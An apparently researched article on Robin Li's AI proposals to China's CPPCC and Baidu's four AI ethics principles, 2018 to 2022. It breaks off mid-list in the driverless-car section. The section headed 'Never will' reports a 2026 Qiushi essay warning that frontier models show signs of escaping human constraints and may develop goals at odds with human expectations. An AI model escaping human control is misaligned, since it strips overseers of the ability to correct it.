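# Robin Li's AI proposals to China's political advisory body and Baidu's AI ethics statements, 2018 to 2024

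## Li's seat in the advisory body and his four principles of AI ethics

Robin Li (Li Yanhong) is the co-founder, chairman and chief executive of Baidu, which runs China's dominant search engine. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were once known together as "BAT", the three giants of the Chinese internet. *Baidu's Robin Li on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang and Yu, 2023) reports that by the early 2020s many observers thought Baidu was falling behind the other two in video, gaming and social media. Its newer investments were in AI. In October 2018 Baidu became the first Chinese member of the Partnership on AI, an industry group that Google, Facebook, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft had founded two years earlier. The group described Baidu as a conglomerate with ventures in autonomous driving, smart assistants and AI services for other firms. Li was still running the company in May 2026, according to Caixin's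 *Baidu CEO Says AI Agents Will Be the Measure of AI Success* (2026).

Li was a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), whose National Committee advises China's government, for most of a decade. Members can send the government written policy suggestions, called proposals (ti'an), and Li submitted proposals on AI year after year. In 2018 he separately set out four principles of AI ethics for companies to follow, and in March 2019 one of his proposals also dealt with AI ethics.

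### How a proposal travels

The Two Sessions are the annual meetings of China's legislature and the CPPCC, normally held in March. The CPPCC has no legislative or administrative power, and Yeh calls membership "largely ceremonial" in *Beijing reshuffles advisory body ahead of Two Sessions conclave in March*.

Under the *Charter of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference* (2024), an English text of the 2018 revision, the CPPCC's three functions are political consultation, "democratic oversight" and taking part in the deliberation of state affairs. In practice, members carry out all three by addressing comments, criticisms and suggestions to the Communist Party and the state. The leaders of the outgoing National Committee review candidates for the next one, and its Standing Committee settles the list through consultation, without a public election. Members serve for five years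 and must uphold the Party's leadership and represent a sector of society. Article 35 also forbids them to use their membership to pursue interests for themselves or for small groups. This rule is awkward for a chief executive who writes proposals about his own industry, and the Charter has no test for distinguishing a sector's interests from a company's.

The CPPCC Guizhou Provincial Committee's *中国人民政治协商会议贵州省委员会提案工作条例* (2024) gives the clearest account of the steps a proposal goes through. It cites the National Committee's rules as its basis, but Guizhou revised it after Li had left the national body, so details may differ from the rules he dealt with. A member may submit a proposal alone or with others. Political parties, people's organisations and CPPCC committees may also submit proposals, during the annual session or between sessions. Each proposal must address one matter and include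 facts, analysis and concrete suggestions.

A proposals committee then screens each submission. Guizhou lists thirteen grounds for refusing to open a file. Some are legal, such as a breach of the constitution, a state secret or a case already before the courts. The committee also turns away academic discussion, vague texts with no concrete suggestion, and proposals that seek to solve a personal problem for the member or a relative or that promote a specific product. A request that cities buy Baidu's software would presumably break the rule against promoting products. Li's 2018 request for a national fund to develop self-driving cars would pass because it names no product, although Baidu was developing such cars. The committee can forward a refused text to a department as an opinion, and the member can rewrite and resubmit it.

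Next the committee assigns the proposal to a department based on its content and the departments' responsibilities. At the national level, this is generally a ministry or commission. On that basis, a proposal on electronic medical records, such as one Li submitted in 2019, would go to health officials. If a proposal involves several departments, either one leads and the others contribute their views, or each replies separately. Cities can also handle proposals from national CPPCC members. The Beijing Municipal Government's *北京市人民政府办理人民代表大会代表建议、批评、意见和人民政治协商会议提案办法* (2014) covers those that need action from the city.

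The department must answer the member in writing. In Guizhou its head must approve the text, staff must consult the member along the way, and the reply is due by 31 October even in difficult cases. If the department doesn't adopt the suggestion, it has to explain why. A dissatisfied member can complain, and the proposals committee will then suggest that the department look again, explain further or write a new reply. The procedure ends there. No step in it lets the member or the CPPCC force a department to do what the proposal asks, so a refusal with reasons is enough to complete the process.

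This makes it hard to tell whether a proposal influenced policy, since a minister may have acted on it or may already have been planning the same thing. Chen and Zhao (2021), in *以协商实现治理*, studied proposals that Shanghai's CPPCC had chosen to post on its website between 2012 and 2020. They found that proposals could help gather public opinion when a policy starts, identify precise measures while officials draft it, and bring in consultation as officials carry it out. They also found that quality varied between policy fields and that the number of proposals members wrote did not match their quality. Their sample is municipal and was selected for display, so if anything it is likely to make the system look better than it is.

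In an article that Beijing Jiaotong University carried, Yang Bing, who heads the office of the national proposals committee, counted more than 5,000 proposals from nearly 2,000 members in a single year, or two or three each. Li tended to submit three, as he did in 2016 and 2019, which was about average. He drew more attention than most members, however. The Xinmin Evening News (2019) reported that when he appeared outside the Great Hall of the People in March 2019, reporters surrounded him to ask what he had brought.

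### Li's years as a member

Li probably joined the CPPCC in 2013. The 12th National Committee began its five-year term that year, and he was taking part in the Two Sessions well before the 13th opened in March 2018. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reported a speech in the Great Hall, apparently at the 2015 session, in which he called for a state-backed "China Brain" programme to advance AI. A year later he submitted three proposals, including one on rules for driverless cars, according to *CEO of China's Baidu Proposed to Develops Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Xu, 2016). These reports don't settle the starting year, because the CPPCC can add members mid-term, but they fit the Xinmin Evening News's remark that 2019 was reportedly the fifth year running in which his proposals dealt with AI.

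Li's second term is easier to date. China Daily's *Baidu's Li calls for investment fund to boost self-driving sector* (2018) shows him arriving for the opening of the 13th National Committee in March 2018, and China Daily's *Baidu head stresses innovation in autonomous driving policies* (2022) lists him as a member four years later. The 2022 session was his last, since he was not on the new membership list of January 2023.

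### Where the four principles come from

Li first presented the four principles on 26 May 2018 at a government big data expo in Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province, according to a timeline in TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019). Google published its own AI principles twelve days later, on 7 June. One later account traces Li's principles to Baidu's 2020 environmental, social and governance (ESG) report, but he had presented them two years earlier.

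He repeated them on 17 September 2018 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *AI to Drive Modernization, Baidu CEO Robin Li Says at WAIC* (Lv, 2018) reported the speech the same day. Fujian University of Technology's compilation of speeches from the conference, *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*, contains the Chinese wording.

| | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI 的最高原则是安全可控 | AI's highest principle is to be safe and controllable |
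| 2 | AI 的创新愿景是促进人类更加平等地获得技术能力 | The vision for AI innovation is more equal human access to technical capability |
| 3 | AI 存在的价值是教人学习，让人成长，而不是取代人、超越人 | AI's value lies in teaching people and helping them grow, not in replacing or surpassing them |
| 4 | AI 的终极理想是为人类带来更多的自由和可能 | AI's ultimate ideal is to bring humanity more freedom and possibility |

The wording has barely changed since. Baidu's press release for its 2022 ESG report, reproduced in MarTech Series' *Baidu's 2022 ESG Report Highlights "Safe and Controllable" as Highest Principle*, listed the same four principles in the same order and said that Li was addressing them "once again".

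Few people outside China would have come across Li's four principles in 2018. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, a survey from December 2018, covered statements by Google, IBM, Microsoft, SAP and Sony but not Baidu's. Six months later, TechNode observed that neither Baidu nor Tencent had published its principles, and that their representatives mostly discussed them in Chinese, to a domestic audience. Anyone who wanted to hold Baidu to its principles had to rely on speeches.

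The Shanghai speech was mostly business advice. Li said a true "AI company" needs three things: AI thinking, meaning a strategy for a world of sensors and connected objects; AI capability, meaning skill in applying technology that others have built; and AI ethics, which includes the four principles. He said a company's development "must" follow these principles. In two sentences of explanation, he said that AI ought to make the world better and free people from the limits of what they can now know, and that the wide linking of data could make privacy problems worse, so companies should build safety, ethics and social concern into their culture.

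### What each principle asks of a company

Li's first principle is that AI should be safe and controllable. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the principle applies to data leaks as well as car crashes. Li confirmed this broad meaning in an interview with The Beijing News on 21 November 2018, which the China Media Project (2018) translated. He said this principle, which he called the highest, means doing no harm to customers' lives and property and protecting their privacy. He added that conviction wasn't enough and that companies had to build secure systems for protecting data.

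On that account, clear breaches would include a driverless car that hits someone because of a fault its maker knew about and a voice assistant that leaks its owner's recordings. Baidu also put "safety and security" first in driving, the field that came nearest to having a working standard at the time. In July 2018 it published recommended practices for production-scale systems in the Apollo Pilot Safety Report, named after its driverless-car platform.

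The principles are harder to apply to privacy. Pandaily's *Baidu CEO* (2018) paraphrases Li as telling a Beijing forum in March 2018, two months before the Guiyang conference, that Chinese consumers favour efficiency at the expense of privacy. If privacy belongs to the highest principle, a company shouldn't be able to trade it away for a quicker service. Li could answer that users are making the trade themselves, and that a company breaks the principle only when it takes data they haven't agreed to give. That position is defensible, but it depends on what counts as agreement, and the four principles don't mention consent.

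"Controllable" is the vaguer half of the phrase. It could mean that engineers can stop a system, that users can overrule it, or that the state can supervise it. Li didn't say which he meant. The phrase also has a political history. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) quotes the researcher Graham Webster, who noted that the same language in Chinese AI principles of 2019 fits "broader trends in Chinese digital governance".

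*Equal access.* Under the second principle, companies should spread technical capability more evenly. In Shanghai, Li told companies to build on open platforms instead of reinventing the wheel, and mentioned that Baidu had just decided to open-source its system for linking driverless cars with smart roads. In the November interview, he said that open platforms let small and medium-sized firms enjoy the benefits of AI directly. Running such a platform is Baidu's business model, so the company gives up little by following the principle as long as openness brings in customers. The principle would restrict Baidu if it wanted to shut out a competitor or set prices that only large firms could pay. Even then, a breach would be hard to prove, because "more equal" gives a direction but no minimum.

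*Human growth.* Li's third principle was that AI should help people grow, not replace them. In the same speech, he said he wasn't especially worried about unemployment, because every technological revolution had replaced many workers with machines and had also created new kinds of work. He did expect large numbers of companies that were slow to adopt AI to go under. The principle therefore can't mean that no one loses a job to a machine, which would also rule out much of what Baidu was building, such as driverless taxis. Li seems to have meant that AI should teach humanity as a whole and that people should stay ahead of it. On that reading, a single product could hardly break the principle, though a tutoring app that gives pupils finished answers would at least go against its spirit.

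*Freedom and possibility.* Li reckoned that traffic jams cost a city like Shanghai around 5% of its GDP and might take up 100 hours a year for each person in a car. Self-driving technology would save some of that time, starting with the search for a parking space. He also described how face recognition had helped to find missing and abducted children. Freedom in this sense means spare time and new abilities. It doesn't obviously include freedom from being watched, which the same face-recognition software can take away. In 2019, TechNode raised that problem about the whole Chinese industry, noting that "smart city" projects in China reliably come with video surveillance, and listed Baidu's work on the new city of Xiong'an among the tech giants' projects.

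Li called the first principle, safety and control, the "highest", which implies that it takes priority over the other three. If a tool would widen access but put users' data at risk, the company should hold it back until it is secure. Li's wording for the other three supports this reading. He called them a vision, a value and an ideal, which are aims, while safety and control limit how a company pursues them. He did not rank the three aims, so the list doesn't settle which comes first when equal access conflicts with human growth.

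Ranking safety strictly above every other aim is also impractical for any product that carries some risk. No car is perfectly safe, so under such a rule Baidu could never put a driverless one on the road. "Highest" must therefore mean something like reaching an acceptable level of safety before pursuing other aims. In 2018 Li didn't say whether the company or the government should decide what level is acceptable.

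### What the four leave out

None of the four principles requires a company to explain how its systems reach their decisions, or establishes who is responsible when a system causes damage. Pony Ma, the chairman of Tencent, raised both issues on the same stage that September, speaking before Li. His four questions to the industry included whether algorithms could become transparent and explainable, and whether a specific person must, in the end, still bear responsibility for what an AI system decides. Ma offered no answers. Li referred to Ma's speech on a different point but did not address these questions.

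Baidu was among the companies that soon backed a broader list, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* of May 2019. Under these principles, developers should make systems more transparent, explainable, traceable, auditable and accountable. In his letter opening the 2022 ESG report, Li wrote that Baidu cared about the fairness and accountability of algorithms, but he then repeated his original four principles unchanged.

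Li's four principles also lacked a means of enforcement, as was true of AI ethics principles nearly everywhere in 2019. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* found that the Chinese principles of the time lacked legal force, much like ethics guidelines in other countries. Li named no one inside Baidu to check products against his principles, and the company did not set up an ethics committee until 2023.

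Li also did not rule out any use of AI. In an earlier version of *Our Principles*, Google promised to list specific applications it would not pursue. A Baidu engineer unsure whether to sell face recognition to a particular customer would have found only a general requirement in Li's list that the system be safe and under control.

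## The 2019 proposal on AI ethics

Li submitted a written proposal on AI ethics to the CPPCC as its annual session opened on 3 March 2019, six months after his Shanghai speech. On 10 March he spoke on the subject at a plenary meeting in the Great Hall of the People. His other two proposals that year were on traffic and electronic medical records. Ethics seems to have been a new topic for him at the Two Sessions. Caixin Global's *Home Appliance Manufacturer Calls for Rural Subsidies at ‘Two Sessions’* reported that he had talked about traffic jams and industrial efficiency in 2017 and driverless cars in 2018.

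According to the Xinmin Evening News's summary of his written proposal, Li wanted the government department in charge to bring together experts from several disciplines, AI companies, industry users and members of the public to research AI ethics and work on its "top-level design". This is a Chinese policy term for a plan that the government sets centrally before anyone works out the details. He wanted the resulting principles to put people at the centre and aim at a better life for ordinary citizens, while leaving room for the industry to innovate. He also wanted companies to start applying them soon.

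### Why Li thought ethics could not wait

Li explained the reasoning behind the proposal in a speech a week later. The fullest English account is China Daily's *AI ethics to come into focus as technology develops* (2019), which appeared on a CPPCC website. Li began by saying that machines had come close to human ability in recognising speech and faces, and had passed it in some respects. He expected them to take over driving, medical diagnosis, teaching and product testing. A machine that does such work, he argued, is no longer just a tool, because it helps people make decisions or partly makes them in their place.

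Li went on to say that nearly every major technology had brought new problems for the economy and society, and that people were already worried about AI. They wondered whether it was safe and controllable, whether machines would replace them, and how to divide responsibility between humans and machines. He also raised privacy. A service that combines someone's identity with records of their behaviour can learn more about them and serve them better, but a company that misuses the combined data can expose them.

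Li argued that people would get more out of AI only after they had a complete set of ethical norms and had worked out their new relationship with machines. He called ethics a stabiliser that had served civilisation for thousands of years. He said China was a world leader in researching and applying AI but had only just begun to discuss AI ethics. Xinhua's *Baidu CEO wants ethics research in AI strengthened* (2019) reported that "a broad consensus has yet to be reached".

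Appealing to self-interest is reasonable for a technology company. People who distrust driverless cars won't ride in them, and a scandal over leaked data can hurt a whole industry. According to South China Morning Post's *China wants to make its own rules for AI ethics*, Li was caught off guard by an online backlash in 2018 after he said Chinese users would trade privacy for convenience, and his ethics proposal "did raise some eyebrows" as a result. But the argument from self-interest works only where the industry's interests match the public's. If a practice makes money and users never notice it, the prospect of a bigger payoff from AI gives a company little reason to stop. Li ended the speech on competition, calling for faster research on ethics and for China to build up its advantages in the industry.

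Li's requests also left out two of the worries he had listed, which were how to define the responsibilities of humans and machines and whether machines would replace people. His four principles did not address the first question either. He asked the government to clarify principles on security, privacy and fairness, but made no request about liability for damage or about job losses.

In the speech, Li said that "some domestic enterprises" had put forward principles of AI ethics, and then listed his own four from 2018 in their original order. He didn't mention Baidu, perhaps out of modesty or perhaps because of the CPPCC's rule against using a seat for the interests of a small group. A listener who didn't know the list could easily have thought that several companies had arrived at it independently.

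### The three requests

Li's first request repeated the written proposal in more detail. He asked government departments to lead the research, clarify the principles, issue guidelines on AI ethics and evaluate issues that came up. Press accounts of the proposal mention no particular ministry, deadline or penalty. A ministry could have satisfied the request by convening a committee and publishing a document. *Tech suggestions and proposals from the 2019 two sessions* (Zhang, 2019) reported that Li was more specific in his proposal on medical records that week, which named the National Health Commission as the body that should take the lead.

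His second request was that leading AI companies set an example in popular fields such as information recommendation, autonomous driving and virtual reality by building ethical principles into their product design and business operations. He also asked them to look for solutions to new ethical problems as they arose and to share what they learned. Li said the aim was for AI's information and services to help people grow, which is close to the wording of his own third principle.

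It makes sense to start with the big firms because they meet the problems first and employ the engineers who can fix them. But the first firms to apply a vague principle also decide what it means in practice, and Baidu stood to be one of them. Sixth Tone (2019) reported that Li confirmed during the same session that Baidu would start a pilot robotaxi service in Changsha later that year. If Baidu settled what "safe and controllable" meant for a driverless taxi, regulators and smaller competitors might have ended up using its definition. Li's call for companies to share their experience would have helped prevent this only if they had also shared their failures.

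Li's third request was that China take an active part in writing global principles of AI ethics. The European Union's expert group had already published draft guidelines in December 2018. Li wanted China to contribute ideas from its traditional culture, such as putting people first, and to help "identify the restricted areas". Caixin Global reported that he meant certain areas of research, which he said should be forbidden because some groups had warned of the danger of using AI as a weapon.

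That went further than his four principles, which didn't rule out any use of AI. But Li gave only weapons as an example of what to prohibit, and he left the rest to international discussion, where agreement would be slow. He didn't propose any limits for Chinese companies in the meantime.

### "Never will"

Zhang reported Li as saying that people didn't need to worry about AI surpassing and dominating humans, because the technology hasn't reached this step "and never will". Three days after that report, Li told the plenary meeting that machines had already gone beyond human ability in some respects, so he presumably meant that no machine would become more capable than people overall and take control of them. If AI can never dominate anyone, then keeping it "controllable" means preventing faults, leaks and misuse, and an ethics guideline needs no rule for a system that resists its operators.

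By 2026 this was an open question in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Its November essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), signed Qing Yuan, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and could even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning in a shorter article on 27 November. Some of the industry was by then pursuing systems that improve themselves, and the Chinese developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The same post cites the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who called the essay the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet that authoritative. It also cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view, not a change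 of policy, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing AI down. These developments don't prove Li wrong about domination, but his "never" looks much less certain than it did in 2019.

### Pony Ma's proposal of the same week

Pony Ma of Tencent also raised ethics that Sunday, submitting a separate text on big data, AI and gene editing, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's tech billionaires back ethical rules to guide development of AI*. Ma was a deputy to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, and made seven suggestions there that year, according to China Daily's *Tech suggestions and proposals from the 2019 two sessions* (2019). Some press reports mistakenly placed him in the CPPCC with Li.

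Ma's title translates roughly as "Suggestion on strengthening technology ethics and putting 'tech for good' into practice". Huanqiu set out its three requests that May:

- The state should write ethical rules for new technologies. Regulators should draw up more detailed ones together with companies, academics and the public, and support self-regulation through ethics reviews, industry bodies and technical standards. China should also promote a common global framework for AI ethics.
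- Lawmakers and regulators should speed up work on legal rules. For data, these would cover collection, use and protection. For AI, they would include safety standards and measures against new kinds of crime.
- Schools, companies and the wider public should learn about technology ethics, with a national programme for digital literacy.

Li and Ma both wanted the government to lead, with companies and the public taking part, and both wanted China involved in global rules. Ma asked for more enforceable measures. He wanted ethics reviews, which a company either carries out or doesn't, and safety standards backed by law, which can lead to penalties, whereas Li asked for principles and guidelines. Li went further on forbidden research, which isn't among Ma's three requests.

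Ma also had business reasons. According to Yang (2019), he told reporters that without guidance from regulators the industry would become "more chaotic", with no uniform rules to follow. Caixin Global reported that he saw a "contradiction" between protecting data and using it, and thought too much protection would stop companies from making the best use of their data. He also said companies should collect user data only when they need it. A large company may prefer a single set of moderate rules to uncertainty, and that may be part of why both men asked for rules.

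### Whether the proposal changed anything

China had two new sets of AI principles by mid-June 2019 and added a longer set of ethics norms in September 2021. All three resemble what Li had asked for, but most of the evidence suggests that the government was not acting on his proposal.

The State Council, China's cabinet, had already set targets for AI ethics rules in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017. The plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), includes a target for 2020 of "initially establishing AI ethical norms, policies, and regulations in some areas" and a target for 2025 of having the beginnings of a system of AI laws and ethical norms. Li cited the 2020 target in his speech. To meet that target, officials would have had to be working on it in 2019 whether or not he submitted a proposal.

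The plan also anticipated much of what Li said. It warned that AI could change employment, violate personal privacy and unsettle international relations. It gave the government a role in formulating ethical regulations and called for China to help manage AI globally. Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2020), in *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence*, read the plan as a bid to become the driving force in defining ethical norms for AI. The plan called for the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI" ten months before Li presented his list in Guiyang, so the state more likely influenced his highest principle than the other way around.

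AI Business' *Leading AI Scientist Appointed To Form China's Ethics Board* (2019) reported that in January 2019 the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence appointed the roboticist Chen Xiaoping to set up an AI ethics committee. The day before Li submitted his proposal, the CPPCC's spokesman said the body had already devoted the first of its fortnightly consultation meetings that term to AI, according to Fan's *Highlights of the CPPCC National Committee news conference* (2019).

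Sources disagree about when the government formed its expert committee on AI governance. New America's *Translation* (2019) cites the committee's chairman, Xue Lan, as saying that the Ministry of Science and Technology established it in March 2019, the month of Li's proposal. Liu's *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (2019) dates its creation to February, in which case Li can't have prompted it. Even if Xue's date is correct, the ministry would have had to read the proposal, agree with it and form a committee within four weeks, when departments usually take months just to reply to a member. None of the committee's seven members came from Baidu. Five came from universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the other two from the online retailer JD.com and the face-recognition firm Megvii.

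Baidu had more direct ways of reaching the people who wrote these documents. Its technology chief, Wang Haifeng, had sat since November 2017 on a 27-member committee that advises the government on AI plans and projects. According to Murphy's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, the full committee attended a conference on carrying out the 2017 plan on 15 February 2019, some two weeks before Li's proposal. Britain's foreign ministry wrote in a blog post (FCDO, 2019) that the first of the new documents, the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019, came out of consultation with Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Any influence Baidu had on the wording of China's AI principles could have come through these channels rather than the CPPCC.

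The table sets the three documents against Li's requests.

| Li's request in March 2019 | Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | Expert committee's eight principles, June 2019 | Ethics norms, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-led research and guidelines | A research academy led the release; universities and institutes endorsed it | The science ministry's expert committee wrote them | The same committee wrote them, in 25 articles |
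| Leading companies apply the principles first | Calls for detailed guidelines by field, with no special role for large firms | Apply to developers, users and others alike | Duties for every supplier of AI |
| A Chinese part in global rules | Calls for global cooperation and no "malicious AI race" | Calls for an international governance framework | Encourage cooperation across borders |
| "Restricted areas" | AI should not harm people; no list of forbidden fields | Prohibit abuse and malicious use; no list | Ban illegal uses and harm to national or public security; no list of forbidden research |

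The match is good on the first and third requests, which the State Council had anticipated. It is poor on a leading role for big companies and a set of forbidden research areas, the two ideas that were more Li's own.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's principles also address topics that Li had left out. They call for informed consent and ways for people to withdraw their data, and they urge caution in promoting applications that could have a huge effect on employment. They also encourage continuous research into the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, meaning systems that would match or far exceed human abilities in all areas. Li had said less than three months earlier that such risks were nothing to worry about.

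In the expert committee's June principles, "secure/safe and controllable" comes fifth of eight, and nothing indicates that it takes priority, as it did for Li. The committee asked for a mechanism to make clear who is responsible among developers, users and those who benefit from a system, an idea Li had raised and then dropped. It also told the industry to avoid data and platform monopolies, which Li, the head of China's dominant search engine, had not proposed.

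The 2021 norms come closest to the guidelines Li wanted. They require AI to remain under human control at all times, give people the right to stop a system, and make humans ultimately responsible for what it does. Suppliers must tell users when a product relies on AI, and must prepare emergency measures and plans for compensating losses. The Chinese text, which Sun Yat-sen University reproduces, also contains a passage on setting an example, which Li had wanted leading companies to do. The committee gave the task to those who manage AI, a category that covers policymaking, resource allocation and supervision.

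The preamble to the norms names the 2017 plan and the June 2019 principles as their basis. It mentions no CPPCC proposal, though such documents rarely do. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), an English translation with a short introduction, notes that the norms include no means of enforcement and no punishment for breaking them. A company that ignored them could therefore be penalised only if it also broke a law.

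Li was due an official reply, which could settle some of this, but no published copy turned up in a search. Some department probably wrote to him. It may have thanked him for a useful idea or told him that the work he wanted was already under way.

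## Proposals on data, driverless cars and support for AI, 2018 to 2022

The press credited Li with at least 19 proposals between 2018 and 2022. Only one was about ethics. In most of the others, he asked the government to open up data, support AI companies or allow driverless cars on the road.

| Session | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | 4 | Open AI platforms; driverless cars; tax breaks in Xiong'an; one that press accounts don't identify |
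| March 2019 | 3 | AI ethics; smart traffic; electronic medical records |
| May 2020 | 4 | AI infrastructure; smart transport; continuing education; personal data from the pandemic |
| March 2021 | 5 | Driverless cars; elderly care; data flow between platforms; AI education; probably cybersecurity training |
| March 2022 | At least 3 | Driverless cars; smart transport to cut carbon; "green AI" |

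Press counts of Li's earlier AI proposals differ. The Xinmin Evening News counted 2019 as the fifth time he had raised AI at the Two Sessions, while Caixin Global counted it as the fourth, perhaps because it left out his 2015 "China Brain" speech. The counts agree for his proposals on driverless cars and smart transport. Huanqiu reported 2020 as the fifth year in a row, and *Baidu's Robin Li to Propose Setting Up Pilot Zones for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Liu, 2022) reported 2022 as the seventh, so both counts start in 2016.

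In March 2018, Li told reporters that over the next five years he would look for topics outside IT and the internet, according to China Daily's *Robin Li seeks support for AI open platform at two sessions* (2018). He probably came closest to this in 2020, when he asked for a larger income tax deduction for people who continue their education. His 2021 proposal on elderly care recommended smart speakers, which Baidu sells.

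### Support for AI companies

In 2018 Li asked for favourable funding and tax policies for companies that open their AI platforms to outside developers, and for the state to foster a group of influential national platforms. AI platforms offer ready-made tools, such as speech recognition, so that small firms don't have to build their own. The usual economic case for a subsidy is that a company gets only part of the benefit from the tools it shares. But Baidu was already opening its platforms to attract customers, so a tax break would have rewarded it for something it planned to do anyway.

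Li's other requests for money that year were even closer to Baidu's plans. He wanted a national investment fund for self-driving cars and subsidies for buyers of intelligent vehicles. China Daily reported that Baidu was then preparing to mass-produce driverless minibuses with the bus maker King Long by the end of July, and to launch self-driving cars in 2019 with JAC, BAIC and Chery. He also asked for more flexible personal and corporate income taxes in Xiong'an, the new city where Baidu had projects.

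By May 2020 the government was promising "new infrastructure", such as 5G and information networks, and Li wanted AI to be a large part of it. According to 01Caijing's *科技大佬兩會建言引關注* (2020), he asked the state to support cloud computing and open platforms, train more AI staff, and get industries to adopt open-source deep-learning platforms that were "autonomous and controllable" (*zizhu kekong*). In Chinese policy language, that phrase usually means technology that China controls and that no foreign supplier can cut off, so "controllable" means something different here than in Li's first principle. Baidu's PaddlePaddle was a Chinese platform of this kind.

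Fan (2020) reported in *Baidu chief calls for greater use of AI, 5G in more sectors* that Li counted AI chips, cloud services, development platforms, deep-learning frameworks and general algorithms as new infrastructure. Baidu was working on all of these.

### Opening up data

Li thought too much of the data that AI systems learn from was inaccessible. In 2019 he asked the state to set up a mechanism for sharing and using traffic data (Fan, 2019, *Baidu chief calls for intelligent transportation solutions*). He also wanted common standards for equipment that lets cars and roads exchange information wirelessly and through sensors. He proposed that suitable cities install smart traffic lights and parking first, followed by the rest of the country.

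Li proposed that hospitals first fill in electronic medical records to a better common standard, which would give China more and better data. Companies, national clinical research centres and professional bodies would then explore uses for the data together and pilot the best ideas, concentrating on major illnesses such as cancer and heart disease. Medical records are highly sensitive, but neither the Xinmin Evening News nor China Daily mentions any provision for patients' consent in its short summary.

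Huanqiu reported that in 2019 Li wanted organisations to offer their data and computing through platforms and interfaces, with clear boundaries on who could get what. A hospital, for example, could let a company use software to find out how many patients responded to a drug without giving it the patients' files. This protects people better than copying whole databases, although someone who asks enough narrow questions may still identify a patient. Li also said the government needed to set standards and take special care to protect users' privacy.

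In 2021 Li told Zhao (2021), in *Baidu CEO on how technology is changing the world*, that he wanted to break down barriers to the free flow of information and have the authorities supervise data security on internet platforms more strictly. China Daily's *Baidu's Li makes a case for using emerging tech to sustain innovation* (2021) reported that he also wanted stronger rules on data sharing. A search engine can find only what other companies let it read, so Baidu stood to gain more than most from open platforms. Users might also have gained, since they could have found more in one place.

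Li's 2020 pandemic proposal was the only one mainly about limiting the use of data. Chinese governments had extended real-name registration and face recognition to purchases of over-the-counter medicine and to all public transport, according to South China Morning Post's *Baidu chief calls for coordinated Chinese government approach* (2020). Li asked for standards on collecting, storing and using personal data in special circumstances, to reduce leaks and abuse, and for a *tuichu jizhi* for data that officials had already gathered. Fan translates this as an "opt-out mechanism", but it could equally mean that the authorities retire the data once the emergency ends. Either version would have protected people more, and most of the burden would have fallen on governments rather than Baidu.

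### The privacy remark of March 2018

Li's best-known statement about data came about three weeks after he submitted his 2018 proposals. Asked about privacy at the China Development Forum in Beijing on 26 March, he said that Chinese people were "more open or less sensitive" about it, and that they were often willing to trade it for convenience, safety or efficiency.

In the same talk he argued for pooling data. In *Permission denied?*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, Moore (2018) quotes him as saying that only 20% of useful data was available online, that companies held the rest, and that their abilities would "rise exponentially" if more of it could be combined. His later requests on traffic, medicine and internet platforms followed the same reasoning.

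Li said Baidu would use personal data provided it thought this would benefit the user who owned the data and the user agreed, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese internet users criticize Baidu CEO*. In Pandaily's fuller text of his answer, he said that people made such trades "under the premise of privacy protection" and that companies needed a better balance between securing data and using it.

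Some users of the microblog Weibo called Li "shameless", and others replied that they were not willing. The more serious criticism was about his second condition. China Daily's *Online trade of users' privacy for convenience too one-sided* (2018) carried a comment from The Beijing News, which argued that user agreements were so long and vague that clicking "I agree" shouldn't excuse taking people's data. The South China Morning Post reported that a Beijing newspaper had tested ten popular Android apps and found that half wouldn't run unless the user granted certain permissions.

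Li also had defenders. One Beijing resident told Sixth Tone's *Are Chinese People 'Less Sensitive' About Privacy?* (2018) that people happily share their location with Baidu Maps and hand over their contact details for coupons. Older survey data gives Li some support. Moore cites a 2013 Boston Consulting Group survey in which half of Chinese respondents were concerned about giving away personal information online, compared with about three quarters in the West. By 2016, however, more than 70% of respondents in a survey cited in Yang's *How much do Chinese people care about privacy?* (2018) considered privacy breaches a serious issue in China.

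Baidu's record made the remark harder to defend. In January 2018 the industry ministry had named Baidu in a warning that internet companies needed to tell users more about how they collected data. Ranking Digital Rights' *2018 Corporate Accountability Index* (2018) gave Baidu the lowest score of any internet or mobile company assessed, because Baidu published so little about its policies on free expression and privacy, but credited it with explaining more clearly what user information it collected. Two weeks after Li's remark, Baidu's president, Zhang Yaqin, said that security and privacy were "the prerequisite for us to do everything else" (Ma, 2018, *Protecting user data is paramount, Baidu chief says*).

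### What Li wanted for driverless cars

Li's requests on driverless cars became bolder as the technology improved. In 2018 he asked the authorities to specify what a company must do to operate self-driving vehicles, and to license those that qualified. He complained that more than 20 American states had laws on autonomous driving, while in China only Beijing and Shanghai had rules. Those rules covered only tests. He also warned of "huge risks" if hackers got into the cars. Zeng Zhiling of LMC Automotive Consulting told China Daily that the vehicles needed more time and testing before mass production and large-scale commercial use.

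In 2021 Li thought the time had come for large-scale commercial use. He proposed that every level of government work with companies, universities and research institutes to achieve it.

The 2022 proposal was the most specific. Li told Liu that advanced driverless cars couldn't get onto the market or obtain a licence, couldn't run without a person on board and couldn't charge fares, and that it was hard to determine who was liable for an accident. He wanted the central government to:

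- guide local governments to allow cars on the road without a safety supervisor, the employee who rides along to take over in an emergency;
- create pilot zones where fully autonomous cars could carry passengers;
- speed up the revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law;
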